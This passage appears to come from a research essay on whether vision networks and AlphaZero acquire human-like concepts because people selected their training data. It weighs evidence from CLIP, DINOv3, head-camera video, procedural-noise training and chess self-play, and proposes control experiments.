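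CLIP's main direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones. CLIP learned from text that people wrote, and people often write about that distinction. AlexNet's main direction separates colourful natural scenes from colourless manufactured objects, and AlexNet learned from ImageNet's human labels. In both cases, nobody annotated the pictures again, but the new network still learned indirectly from human categories.

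The labels from DINOv3 are the most informative here because neither DINOv3 nor the network trained on its labels learned from human category labels or text. With eight or more classes, that network was still closer to human similarity judgments than one trained on ImageNet's categories. This is good evidence that a network can form a human-like arrangement of broad categories without anyone supplying those categories.

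This result doesn't show that the photographs alone would be enough if people hadn't selected them. DINOv3 learned from pictures that people took, and Mehta and Bonner then applied it to ImageNet. The directions of greatest variation and the medians both depend on the images in the collection. CLIP's second direction, for example, separates big cats from fruit on branches. Few people would call that the second most important distinction in the visual world, and a collection with fewer animals would probably produce a different second direction.

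The coarse networks' higher similarity scores are hard to interpret because most THINGS triplets compare very different objects. A network can therefore score well by putting large distances between broad categories, which coarse training encourages. The 1,000-class network may compute the same distinctions but represent them less strongly, as the networks of Lampinen and colleagues did with their hard task. The brain data partly support this reading. When Mehta and Bonner let an encoding model reweight the features, coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network at eight classes and matched it by 32, but showed no clear advantage over it. However, keeping only the strongest few directions of the 1,000-class network didn't reproduce the coarse network's scores, so discarding fine detail doesn't fully explain the difference.

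### Changing the photographs

Konkle and Alvarez also varied the pictures while keeping the self-supervised method. They trained networks on another collection of objects, on scenes, on faces, and on mixtures of all three. The brain scores differed from those of the ImageNet version by less than 0.044 on average, on a correlation scale. The network trained only on close-up faces was the clear outlier and did worse on the rotated items.

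On the 72 everyday objects, however, the faces-only network matched the ImageNet version in the front region. It had never been trained on pictures of everyday objects, so that score can't depend on having learned concepts of them. The ImageNet version's equal score therefore isn't evidence of such concepts either.

Conwell and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect of the factors they compared. The two results are compatible if all the effects are fairly small, or if ordinary photo collections are too similar to reveal a large effect. Raugel and colleagues tested a much bigger change in training images. They trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter DINOv3 from scratch on 10 million images each, one on DINOv3's usual photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells.

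Training improved the match with human brain responses for all three copies of the network. Even from pictures of cells, a network apparently learns something useful about photographs of kitchens and dogs. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs scored significantly higher in most brain regions, from the first visual area of the cortex to parts of the prefrontal cortex. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary photographs are closer to what human brains receive.

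The experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from human framing. Satellite images have no photographer centring a subject, but they also lack dogs, side views and nearby objects. The brain data came from people looking at photographs taken by other people, which favours a network trained on similar pictures. A closer comparison would use ground-level images from a camera that nobody aims, such as one on a delivery robot, and pedestrians' photographs of the same streets.

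Recordings from children's head cameras come closer to unselected data. Nobody collects them by category or waits for a good shot, and much of the footage shows the same few rooms and toys. In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on video from three young children and found that the networks learned useful high-level visual categories without labels. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) reached a similar conclusion with newer methods and recordings from individual children.

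Those networks learned from separate frames. Orhan, Wang and Lake (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained models on video sequences recorded when the child was between 6 and 31 months old. These models learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than image models trained on the same recordings. An object's movement therefore seems to provide some of the information that a photographer's framing would otherwise provide.

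These studies make it unlikely that recoverable object categories depend on a collection like ImageNet, but they are weaker evidence about brain-like structure. Konkle and Alvarez tested one network trained on the head-camera recordings, and it didn't explain the missing variation in the front region. They also cite work on monkeys by Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in which training networks on such video gave weaker but generally similar brain scores. People also influence what the footage shows, because children look at what interests them and adults fill the home with toys and picture books.

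### Training on noise

Networks can be trained without any photographs. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images from simple random processes. The images came from statistical image models, image-generating networks with random weights, and procedural graphics programs, which draw pictures according to rules. The networks learned with a contrastive method, as SimCLR does. They performed well even when the images looked nothing like the real world, provided that the images were diverse and shared certain structural properties with real ones.

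Training on noise doesn't require a photographer, but it still requires a researcher who knows which properties of real images to imitate. A network trained this way has never processed a picture of a dog, so it can't have formed the concept during training. If a probe still scores well at identifying dogs from the network's representations, the category must come from the probe's labels and from general features such as edges and textures.

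A network trained on procedural data instead of real images would make a useful second baseline, alongside an untrained network. Comparing the two would show what generic visual learning adds. Only the remaining difference between the procedurally trained network and one trained on real images could reflect exposure to real dogs. Researchers are still developing this kind of training data. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), for example, uses procedural data as a warm-up for vision transformers.

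### What self-play leaves in

Self-play involves no photographs, framing or distortions chosen by people, which makes it striking that probes found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. But people still supplied the game. They revised the rules of chess over centuries and kept playing it, presumably because it rewards ideas that people can form. If good play had made no sense to anyone, chess would probably not have survived long enough to become a test for AI. Choosing chess may therefore favor human-like concepts, somewhat as choosing well-framed photographs does.

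The rules of chess may also force a network to learn some of these concepts. An extra queen usually wins and the game ends when a king can't escape, so a network that predicts results accurately needs something that correlates with material and something that correlates with king safety. Finding both in AlphaZero shows that different learners facing the same demands can reach similar solutions, which fits the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is much weaker evidence about photographs, because DINO has no comparable need to separate dogs from wolves.

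A controlled version of the chess study could keep the network architecture and probes but change the rules to those of losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces and the king has no special status. If a probe for king safety did no better on a network trained this way than on an untrained one, the rules of ordinary chess must have led AlphaZero to learn the concept. If the probe still scored well, its success on AlphaZero would be weaker evidence that AlphaZero had learned to protect its king.

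A second experiment could train one copy of a network on human games and another by self-play. Any concept that appeared only in the copy trained on human games would probably come from human habits of play, since the rules would be the same for both.
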